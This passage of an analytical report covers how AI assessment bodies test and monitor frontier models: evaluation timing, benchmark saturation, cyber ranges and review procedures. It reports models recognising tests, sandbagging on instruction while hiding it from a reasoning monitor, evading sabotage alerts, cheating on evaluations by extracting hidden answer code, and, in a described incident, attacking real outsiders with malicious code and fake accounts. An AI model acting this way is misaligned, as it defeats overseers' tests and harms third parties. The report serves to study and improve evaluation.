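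Developers may also change a model after the testers have finished. Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra that OpenAI considered representative. Testing such a version is probably good enough for measuring a broad ability such as writing code, but a small amount of further training can change how often a model refuses requests. Testers can check for such changes by repeating a few quick tests on the released version.

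Developers often finish safeguards last. Unless testers return to check a repair, such as the one OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6, the public has only the developer's claim that it worked. For Astra, OpenAI found more jailbreaks in its own late searches and says it addressed those too. Tests with safeguards off avoid this problem because they measure the underlying model, but they provide little information about what an ordinary user could do.

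### Models that recognise a test

A longer window would not solve every problem, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was under evaluation. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and found such signs in the written reasoning in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In Apollo's tests, the figure for Astra reached 51% at the highest setting for reasoning effort.

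When a model recognizes that it is being tested, the result can be biased in either direction. The model might behave well because it expects to be graded, or attack a target because it has worked out that the target is fake. The UK institute could not tell how far Astra's simulated attacks were due to Astra recognizing that the targets were fake. If Astra attacks only when it is right that a target is fake, the results are much weaker evidence of danger. But a model that attacks whatever it believes is fake is still dangerous if it is sometimes wrong, and in earlier incidents other companies' models described real systems as simulated before acting outside their instructions.

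Evaluators can check for bias by leaving out the runs in which a model mentions a test. OpenAI did this with its replayed tasks, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The check is useful but relies on models writing down their suspicions. Astra's reasoning is often short, and the model can control what it writes far better than earlier models could.

Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, is the most worrying possibility for an institute that measures dangerous abilities. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of hazardous knowledge, its score fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to hide this, a monitor reading its reasoning detected fewer than 11% of the questions it had failed on purpose. The same monitor detected nearly all of Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this is not evidence that it sandbags on its own. But testers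 could not rely on such a monitor to detect a model that did, and OpenAI reached the same conclusion.

More realistic tests should make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI showed another model pairs of runs, one original and one replayed, and asked which was real. The model picked the replayed run 43% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. An outside institute would need similar records of real work to copy this method, and developers hold most of them. At a minimum, the institute can include with every result on behaviour how often the model mentioned being tested.

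### Models that companies use before release

A developer's staff may use a model for weeks before the public can. METR argued in January 2025 that models can therefore be dangerous before release. Someone could steal the model, an employee could misuse it, or the model could cause harm through its access to the company's systems. A test at launch comes too late to prevent any of these. The Hugging Face breach supports the argument, since OpenAI's agents broke out during its internal evaluations, when no customer was using them.

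OpenAI tests models before internal use as well as before release. For Astra, it introduced evaluations that a model must pass before staff can use it as a coding agent, followed by a period of restricted use. It also encrypted the model's files and monitored all work in which the model used tools, with alerts to people who could stop it. It paused work that did not meet these rules.

These are substantial measures, but OpenAI designed them and judges whether they work. In its own tests, Astra could sometimes avoid triggering the most urgent alert when told to commit sabotage. An outside check would be more convincing at this stage, when the company is also under pressure to start using the new model.

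Neither the institutes' testing arrangements nor the American order requires anyone to examine a model before staff start using it, although both can cover more than public use. The UK institute placed Astra in a simulated AI company, asked it to help with safety research and found no sabotage. The American order covers models "under development", so a company could request a review well before launch. An agreement could require outside testing when a model first goes into wide internal use, but institutes would then spend scarce time on unfinished models and have to repeat some tests later.

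### A worked example: ten days and six testers

Suppose an institute has six testers and gets access to a model ten working days before launch, which gives it 60 person-days. Its government wants to know whether the model makes hacking or biological attacks easier and whether the safeguards hold. The task sets are ready. The figures below are invented to show how the institute might divide the time.

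| Work | Choice | Person-days | What the report may claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the version, check access and repeat some old tests | Full | 6 | Whether results are comparable with those for the last model |
| 100 short hacking tasks, five attempts each | Full | 6 | The success rate on these tasks |
| Ten long simulated break-ins | Sample of three, up to 40 hours each | 9 | That the model can do a task it completed, but not that it cannot do one it failed |
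| Biology questions with fixed answers | Full | 4 | The score, with refusals counted as wrong and as right |
| 150 open-ended laboratory problems that experts must mark | Sample of 40 | 6 | An approximate score |
| Attempts to get past the safeguards | Two testers for six days | 12 | How long the first success took, or that two testers found none in six days |
| Simulated chances to attack forbidden targets | 300 automated runs, with staff reading 60 | 6 | An upper limit on the rate in these simulations |
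| Trials with volunteers, tests of persuasion, other languages | Drop | 0 | Nothing, and the report lists them as untested |
| Quick tests of the final version | Sample | 3 | Whether the earlier results still apply |
| Analysis and writing | Full | 8 | – |

Testers should start the long break-in tests on the second day, because a faulty set-up can waste a 40-hour run. They should check the final version on the ninth day, if the developer has finished it by then.

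The samples limit how precise the report can be. If the model solves half of the 40 laboratory problems, its score on all 150 could plausibly be about 13 percentage points higher or lower. If it attacks no forbidden target in 300 runs, the institute can say with 95% confidence that the true rate in these simulations is below about 1%, but it should not say that the model never attacks one. When the UK institute made it clearer that the internet was off limits, Astra still attacked in 2 of 500 runs. A model with that rate would make no attacks in 300 runs about 30% of the time.

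The report could therefore say that the model completed one of three simulated break-ins without help, or that two testers failed to get past its safeguards in six days. It could not say that the model was safe. It also could not say that the model adds nothing to a skilled attacker's abilities, because nobody compared how attackers performed with and without it.

If the developer brings the launch forward by three days, the institute loses 18 person-days. It could drop the expert marking and the simulated temptations and halve the work on safeguards. It should keep the check of the final version, because without it nobody can tell whether the other results apply to the model the public gets.

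## Measuring and investigating models after release

Once a model is public, testers no longer have to finish by launch day. They can give it the same tasks as earlier models, under the same conditions, and add the result to a series. They can also find out why something went wrong in a test. By the time they publish, though, the developer has often released a newer model.

### Building a series

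In a useful series, scores change only because the models do, so the body has to keep the tasks, instructions, tools, scoring rule and computing budget the same. The budget is easy to overlook, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in mid-2026 that raising the usual cap on computing power changed both how capable models appeared and how fast the leading ones seemed to improve. A body can run each model twice, once at a fixed budget for comparison with older models and once at the largest budget available, to avoid underestimating what the model can do. When it changes the tasks, it should also run a few older models on the new tasks so that the two parts of the series overlap.

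AISI published its first Frontier AI Trends Report on 18 December 2025. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had tested more than 30 models since November 2023 and shared the results mainly with government and AI companies. The *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists subjects including hacking, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour and safeguards. The institute's blog listed no second edition as of 25 November 2026, so the gap between editions will be at least eleven months.

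In the meantime, the institute has published single findings as short posts. In May 2026 it reported that the length of hacking task that leading models could complete was doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up. In July it reported that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. With results for the older closed models already on file, this kind of comparison mostly requires testing the new open ones.

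### METR's time-horizon series

METR's time-horizon series is the best-known example, and the earlier estimate of how fast reports go out of date depends on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours. For some tasks, METR lacks reliable times and uses experts' estimates.

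These people are new to the task, as a freelance contractor would be. Someone who already knew the software would probably be faster, so a two-hour task in the series may take a company's own staff less time.

METR then runs the AI model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which is an S-shaped curve for probabilities. In its simplest form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

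p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The 80% time horizon is h / 4^(1/b), so if b is 1 and h is four hours, the model has an 80% chance on tasks of one hour. A single headline figure can hide this difference, and a body that quotes a time horizon should always give the reliability.

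Success on individual tasks does not follow the curve closely. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The roughly 1,000 runs could in theory finish in a day, but METR needs at least one to two weeks per model. Staff have to find a set-up that suits the model, repair broken tasks and restart runs. They also look for cheating, where the model gets a high score by exploiting a fault in the test or breaking its rules. Software flags suspicious runs and several people check them.

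Cheating by a model can make an evaluation result almost unusable. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same standard set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such runs. AISI also found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations that summer. Any body that runs a series of evaluations should set a fixed rule for handling these runs and publish two results, one that counts cheating as failure and one that leaves out the suspect runs.

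#### When models outgrow the tasks

The curve can locate the 50% point only if the model fails on enough long tasks. If it solves most of them, the data set a lower limit on its ability but only a very loose upper limit. METR measures this uncertainty by refitting the curve to many random resamples of the data. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, the 95% range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top is 12 times the bottom, or more than three and a half doublings. At one doubling every four months, that is over a year of progress. Comparisons between two models on the same tasks are more precise because some of the error is common to both.

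METR had tried to prepare by enlarging its set of tasks in January 2026 from 170 to 228 and raising the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But in its February progress report, it already described the larger set as nearly saturated. In March it corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20% but affected older ones less. Small choices in the analysis matter more near the limit of a test. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the previous few months was real or a statistical artefact.

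When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It added no other model until at least mid-August, although developers had released several, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A year earlier, it had added o3 and o4-mini the day OpenAI released them. METR warns readers not to treat the series as a complete record, and a gap may mean only that the staff were busy.

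METR extended the series in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI tests, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

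Timing people on very long tasks is expensive. If three professionals each spend 100 hours on one task, METR has to pay for 300 hours of work to get a single data point. It can estimate the times instead, but then part of the error range comes from those estimates, and running the model more often won't reduce that part.

### How tests lose their value

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the clearest recent case of saturation. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes it as 50 problems that take most mathematicians several weeks. The best score was about 5% in July 2025. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Epoch had corrected the benchmark in between, but the corrections explain little of the improvement. Even if two-fifths of the Tier 4 problems were originally faulty, as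 in the easier tiers, the starting score would rise only to about 8%.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering tasks, stopped being useful while its top score was still well short of 100%. OpenAI said in February 2026 that models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises scores, and that many of the automatic checks it audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers them. A model stuck at 85% on such a test may have solved everything that can be solved, so an assessment body should audit a sample of the failures before concluding that models have room to improve.

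Replacing a test's questions can make it useful again after a model reaches the top score. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, but only 39% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt from security flaws of the previous three months. The 61-point gap may not be entirely due to the model remembering older flaws, because the rebuilt version may also be harder for other reasons. Either way, later models have room to improve on the new questions.

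Assessors can also test models on different work. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work and marked the results by hand. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Marking by hand is slow and the scores depend on the marker, but this test found a gap between the two models that the index did not show.

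### The UK institute's simulated networks

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that the models try to break into. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives the results for a later version of the model, which also beat Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system.

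The institute then built harder ranges. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. A security firm helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The range uses many recommended defences and has no deliberately planted way in. The institute published the results on 1 December.

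| Range | Model | Successful runs | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | – |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | – |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours, $429 |
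| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cautions that the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what the public can do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. A real company with alert staff could be harder to attack. Still, the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for hacking ability.

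Twelve successes in 12 runs give 95% confidence that the true success rate under these conditions is above about 78%. A better model could not score higher, but time and cost can still distinguish models. GPT-6.2 Astra took little more than a third as long as GPT-6 Astra and cost two-fifths as much, which a table of pass rates would not show. A body should record time and cost from the first run, because it may need them once every model passes.

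### When to build the next test and retire the old one

The institute's chief executive wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Suppose the length of task that models can complete doubles every D months, a new test takes B months to build, and the body wants it to last another U months. The test's hardest tasks must then be 2^((B+U)/D) times as long as those the best model can complete when the work starts. The table uses the five months that Zero Energy took.

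| How long the test should last after completion | If task length doubles every 7 months | If it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 times as long | 7 times as long |
| 12 months | 5 times as long | 19 times as long |

Both rates are minimum estimates of progress on hacking, which may be faster. Length is also only one kind of difficulty. A network with better defences can be harder to break into without taking longer to describe or attack.

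A body should therefore keep at least one finished test that no model has passed, and be building another. Waiting for the first success before building a replacement is too late. On The Last Ones, a new version of the same model doubled the success rate, while a replacement test took five months. A body could reasonably start building the next test when the best model completes, on average, half the steps of the hardest one, even if it has never finished.

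When to retire a test with a fixed set of questions depends on how many questions it has. On a 50-question test, a score of 90% has a standard error of about four percentage points. The gap between a model scoring 90% and one scoring 98% is then only about 1.7 times its own standard error, too small to rule out chance at the usual 5% threshold. A 50-question test therefore cannot reliably rank models once they score around 90%. With 500 questions, the same gap would be clear, so the test could stay in use for longer. A body should also stop using a test for rankings if an audit finds that the percentage of faulty questions is larger than the percentage-point gap between the leading models' scores.

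The old test is still worth running after that, since it is cheap and can reveal a model that has unexpectedly become worse. But the body should stop using it as the headline result and explain why, because readers may otherwise mistake the flat line at the top of the chart for a halt in progress.

### Investigating what went wrong in a test

A series of measurements can show that models' behaviour has changed but seldom shows why. AISI had to explain models' behaviour in its own tests after an incident in July 2026. It had given models internet access during hacking exercises, as was normal for its tests at the time, and the models' cyber safeguards were off. From 25 to 28 July, some of the models acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. In its first report, quoted by Willison, AISI counted 19 such cases in 122 attempts and said it knew of no resulting harm. Anthropic's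 *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these cases to Claude Mythos 5, in 43 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

The first report came out on 4 August, a week after the incident, and described what had happened and what the institute was doing about it. AISI published the slower investigation on 23 October, 87 days after the incident.

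In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model attacked because it had mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. In long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person, and let the model continue in a simulation without internet access. They also asked it directly whether an attack would do harm.

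After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Yet it still attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%, but an honest mistake can't explain those three attacks. The researchers call the pattern motivated reasoning because the model's bad arguments always favoured continuing the attack. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI from a file of instructions for AI coding tools, although many human programmers keep such files.

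They then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how common the behaviour was.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
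| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column affects how to read the zeros. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might go ahead. The low rates for newer Claude models are also hard to interpret because these models more often recognised that the exercise was testing their conduct, whereas Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fake.

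Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model says its surroundings are simulated, because models are sometimes wrong about this.

A test in launch week could have found the 60% rate if a set of scenarios had been ready, but it could not have shown that Mythos 5 kept attacking after it had the facts, because the researchers first needed a real incident to replay. They also needed time to agree terms with Anthropic that let a few people at each organisation read the full records. The delay let them include Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. Anthropic did a separate analysis, and METR is to receive the records for an independent review.

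The wait also meant that senators did not have the institute's findings about the cause when METR's president testified to a US Senate subcommittee about AI agent incidents on 30 September (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Those findings were still more than three weeks away. But because the institute had published a short factual account first, in August, the senators could at least draw on that.

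### Reviewing a company's own risk report

METR's reviews of Anthropic take about as long but examine the company's argument instead of one incident. Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (2026) came out on 14 August and covers February to July. It is 186 pages long, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and raises its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

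Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. These caveats matter more than the agreement on the rating. If the risk is low because the models have limited ability, the conclusion will stop holding as they improve, and readers who see only the "low" rating will not know that.

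A launch-week test measures behaviour, so it could not have checked this chain of reasoning. The reviewers could ask what each claim depended on and read examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. Those examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report and call their review "relatively lightweight".

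METR had much more access for a second review, on whether AI could dangerously speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. That finding came out on 5 November, nearly four months later, so it was late as a warning, though it is still useful for judging Anthropic's methods.

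| Product | Starting point | Published | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's first report on the July incident | Incident ended 28 July | 4 August | 7 |
| AISI's Zero Energy results for GPT-6.2 Astra | Testing ended 13 November | 1 December | 18 |
| METR's pilot report on four AI companies | Assessment period ended 16 March | 19 May | 64 |
| METR's review on misalignment | Risk report of 14 August | 20 October | 67 |
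| METR's review on automated research | Risk report of 14 August | 5 November | 83 |
| AISI's investigation of the July incident | Incident ended 28 July | 23 October | 87 |

The pilot report, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, covered the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. The previous Anthropic review was no quicker. METR published it on 8 May 2026, and the risk report it reviewed was dated February. A body that commissions this kind of work should expect to wait two to three months and ask for an interim statement if a threshold may already have been crossed.

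### Watching real use

Some behaviour appears only when people use a model for long, ordinary work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic added a 24-hour review before its staff could use Mythos Preview widely as an agent. But the most worrying behaviour emerged later, while staff were using the model under monitoring. The institute concludes that developers should rely more on releasing models in stages and monitoring them in use.

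The developers hold nearly all the records this would require, and even they can miss things. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests and on 30 July disclosed three cases in which its models had gained access to outsiders' systems. In August, while assembling records to give to METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which included a fourth case from January. It then searched about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. No outsider could have run that search, but the company found the fourth case because an outsider had asked for records, which is a good argument for making such requests routinely.

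Without company records, an assessment body can use public incident databases, which have the gaps already described, or measure use indirectly. In spring 2026, AISI analysed 177,000 tools built for AI agents to find out what tasks people were giving the agents. This kind of analysis can show that agents are moving into banking, for example, sooner than a survey would, but it can't show how often they make serious mistakes.

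For that, a body needs regular figures from the developers: how many agent runs took place, what share the company monitored, how many it flagged and how many of those a person confirmed as misconduct. The number of runs matters as much as the number of cases. If confirmed cases rise from 40 to 60 while runs rise from 10 million to 30 million, the rate of confirmed cases has halved. The figures should also come with a log of changes to the monitoring, because a filter that isn't running produces no flags, which looks the same in a chart as no misuse. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that one of its filters for chemical and biological misuse had an unnoticed gap for eleven months.

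Companies also control what outsiders may publish. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's summary of its GPT-5.6 Sol test. In October, Anthropic could veto METR's first review, though it removed nothing. For the November review, Anthropic could redact only information that was not public, and METR could tell readers whether the redactions affected its conclusions. A body negotiating access could reasonably start from the November terms, which are the best of the three, and also ask for the right to choose which records the company searches.

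## Checking, agreeing and correcting under time pressure

Once an assessment body has its evidence, it still has to check its text and get people to agree on it. The checks vary widely in how long they take and what they achieve.

### What each check buys

The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, has one of the most thorough procedures. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports from UN environmental meetings, experts review a first draft, experts and governments review a second, and governments review a third. Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

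Outside reviewers find errors and omissions that the authors missed, so their review is probably the last check a body should drop. A body can speed it up by sending each reviewer only the pages on their own subject. Some bodies cite only studies that have passed peer review at a journal. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), reporting on an expert meeting it held with Oxford's Martin School, pointed out that this rules out the most current information, which AI companies hold. A body can have its own reviewers examine such information instead.

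Balancing regions and disciplines takes time mostly at the start. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the UN's AI panel, limits how many members can share a nationality or an affiliation, and requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Members serve for three years, so the panel does not have to search for new members for every report. Balance also affects what a panel notices. The UN panel's preliminary report describes a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" in a message to a patient, an error that a panel from two or three rich countries might well have missed.

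When governments comment on a draft, they can correct mistakes about their own countries and point out sentences that officials would misread, but the authors remain free to disagree. Line-by-line approval of the summary removes that freedom, though a government that has approved a sentence will find it hard to dispute the science later. That commitment is worth a long wait before a treaty negotiation, but seldom for a finding about a model that its developer may replace within months.

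### Three rules for agreement

The IPCC requires governments to agree on the summary, while scientists remain responsible for the underlying evidence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes this as a balance between political legitimacy, which comes from governments feeling that a body responds to them, and scientific credibility, which comes from independence. It attributes the long cycles of the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart partly to the many layers this balance requires.

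The UN's AI panel was set up to be more independent of governments. Its members serve in a personal capacity, and the resolution gives governments no vote on the text of its reports. Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In his Council on Foreign Relations analysis, he reports that developing countries wanted a limited channel for governments to guide the panel, which richer countries strongly opposed. The resolution also left out how the panel should set its rules of procedure, because governments could not agree.

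The panel describes its preliminary report as a "broad consensus". This wording saved time, but readers cannot tell whether one member or fifteen objected to a given finding. A critique in the online magazine Tech Policy Press argues that the panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus. This objection is fair, and the panel could address it without much delay. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested letting an advisory council add dissenting footnotes to the annual report, and approve the report by a two-thirds majority if it could not reach consensus. Under the same rules, 27 members of a 40-member panel could approve a disputed sentence, and the others could explain their disagreement in a footnote.

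The chair, Yoshua Bengio, has final responsibility for the International AI Safety Report. Its international advisers comment on the text, but none can block a sentence. This is the fastest of the three rules, and it let Bengio add a late note on OpenAI's o3 to the first edition without reopening the text. However, a government that distrusts the chair has little reason to trust the report.

A body could use different approval rules for different kinds of content. It could let the chair approve facts and corrections, and ask members to agree on what the facts mean, recording any dissent. It could then seek government approval only for the few sentences that governments will have to act on together.

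### What shortcuts cost

Medical researchers have measured how often faster review methods give different answers. A rapid review is a systematic review that skips some steps to save time. In *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* (2019), Marshall, Marshall and colleagues took the main results of 2,512 Cochrane reviews, removed the studies that each shortcut would have missed and recalculated the results. They measured changes in the odds ratio, which compares the odds of an outcome, such as recovery, with and without a treatment.

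| Shortcut | Change under 5% | Change of 5% to 20% | Change of 20% or more | No usable data left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search only PubMed, a free medical database | 81% | 8% | 7% | 4% |
| Leave out studies over 20 years old | 71% | 9% | 10% | 11% |
| Leave out trials with fewer than 50 people | 68% | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| Use only the largest trial | 34% | 21% | 43% | 2% |
| Leave out studies over 5 years old | 19% | 12% | 19% | 49% |

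Searching only one database was by far the safest shortcut. The cases in the last column are less dangerous than they look, because a team that finds nothing knows it has to search further. A team that relies on the largest trial almost always gets an answer, but has no warning when that answer is far off. Searching one database is probably less reliable in practice than in the simulation, which assumed that reviewers would find every relevant study in PubMed. In an earlier test that Marshall and colleagues cite, a similar database contained 92% of the relevant studies, but the reviewers' searches found only 73%.

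Shortcuts that change a review's numerical results do not always change its conclusions. Marshall and colleagues could not test conclusions, but they cite a reanalysis of 60 Cochrane reviews in which 8% to 27% of conclusions were likely to change, depending on the shortcut. *Methods for Developing Evidence Reviews in Short Periods of Time* describes a comparison of rapid and full reviews of new medicines in which the main conclusions were similar in 20 of 21 cases. In *Combining abbreviated literature searches with single-reviewer screening*, rapid reviews of two cancer topics reached the same conclusions as the full Cochrane reviews, though the conclusion for one topic would have been less certain. Whether these error rates are acceptable depends on the decision. In a survey of 556 guideline developers and policymakers, the median respondent would accept a 10% risk of a wrong answer in exchange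 for speed.

The shortcuts may not save much time. Systematic reviews take an average of 67 weeks from registration to publication, while adapting a search for one more database takes a librarian about five hours. Marshall and colleagues suggest that rapid reviews may be quick mainly because they ask narrower questions and are done by experienced teams with firm deadlines. If so, a body short of time should narrow its question before it drops a check.

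#### What changes between a preprint and a journal article

The COVID-19 pandemic provided a test of journal peer review, because researchers posted thousands of preprints before journals had reviewed them. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared the abstracts of 184 preprints with the published versions. A main conclusion had changed substantially in 17.2% of the COVID-19 papers and 7.2% of the others. Only one published abstract contradicted its preprint version.

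Two other studies report very different rates of changed conclusions, largely because they define a change differently. *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* looked at 139 studies with more than one version and found that the abstract's conclusion had changed in 24%. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19*, found a changed conclusion in only 2 of 119 trials, although 55% differed in some respect. Bai and colleagues counted a change only if the authors reversed their view of whether the treatment worked, which is closer to Brierley's single contradiction than to the 17.2%. Together, the studies suggest that authors seldom reverse their conclusions between preprint and publication but fairly often change how strong or broad those conclusions are.

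The median trial took 186 days to go from preprint to journal. AI's time horizon on software tasks grows roughly two- to threefold in that time, so a body that waited for journals would usually describe older models. It can use preprints, provided it treats the size of an effect as less settled than its direction. It should also watch for preprints that never reach a journal. In Bai's sample, 22% of preprints did not, and trials that were small or had a high risk of bias were less likely to be published.

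### Whether speed is unfair

Faster checking may be accurate enough but still exclude people. A rich country can assign a team to review a draft within two weeks, while a poorer one may have a single official who also covers telecommunications. Critics outside government are short-staffed too. If only well-staffed governments and companies comment in time, the final text will reflect their concerns, and others will have good reason to reject it.

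Governments have argued since January 2024 about when the IPCC should publish its next assessment. Many want all three main volumes in 2028, in time for a UN review of climate action that ends that November. A *Q&A* by the climate news site Carbon Brief reports that India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the most vocal supporters of a later date for two of the volumes. They argue that developing countries need more time to review drafts. Kenya's representative also wanted its researchers to have more time to publish work that the assessment could cite. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, adds that the IPCC selected its authors only in August 2025, which leaves them less than three years.

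Other developing countries reply that a late report is the greater injustice. Vanuatu said that delay would deprive countries of science they need before important negotiations. Carbon Brief's *IPCC meeting in Sofia fails to agree timeline for seventh assessment report* describes an open letter in which 40 IPCC authors from developing countries argued for finishing by mid-2028. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October meeting in Addis Ababa quotes a Pacific island envoy calling the delay a "travesty". Kari de Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, sees both obstruction and legitimate concerns about inclusion. That seems right, because a country can have a good argument for more time and also an interest in the report coming out late.

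Governments have spent almost three years without agreeing on a timetable for the IPCC's seventh assessment report (AR7). The four options they considered in October differ by at most ten months, with the last volume due between September 2028 and July 2029. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that on 4 December governments agreed a budget but put off the timetable decision until March. The IPCC's chair had warned that publishing everything in 2028 would require a decision by the end of 2026, so the countries that want more time may get it without persuading the others. Scientists have kept drafting the report in the meantime.

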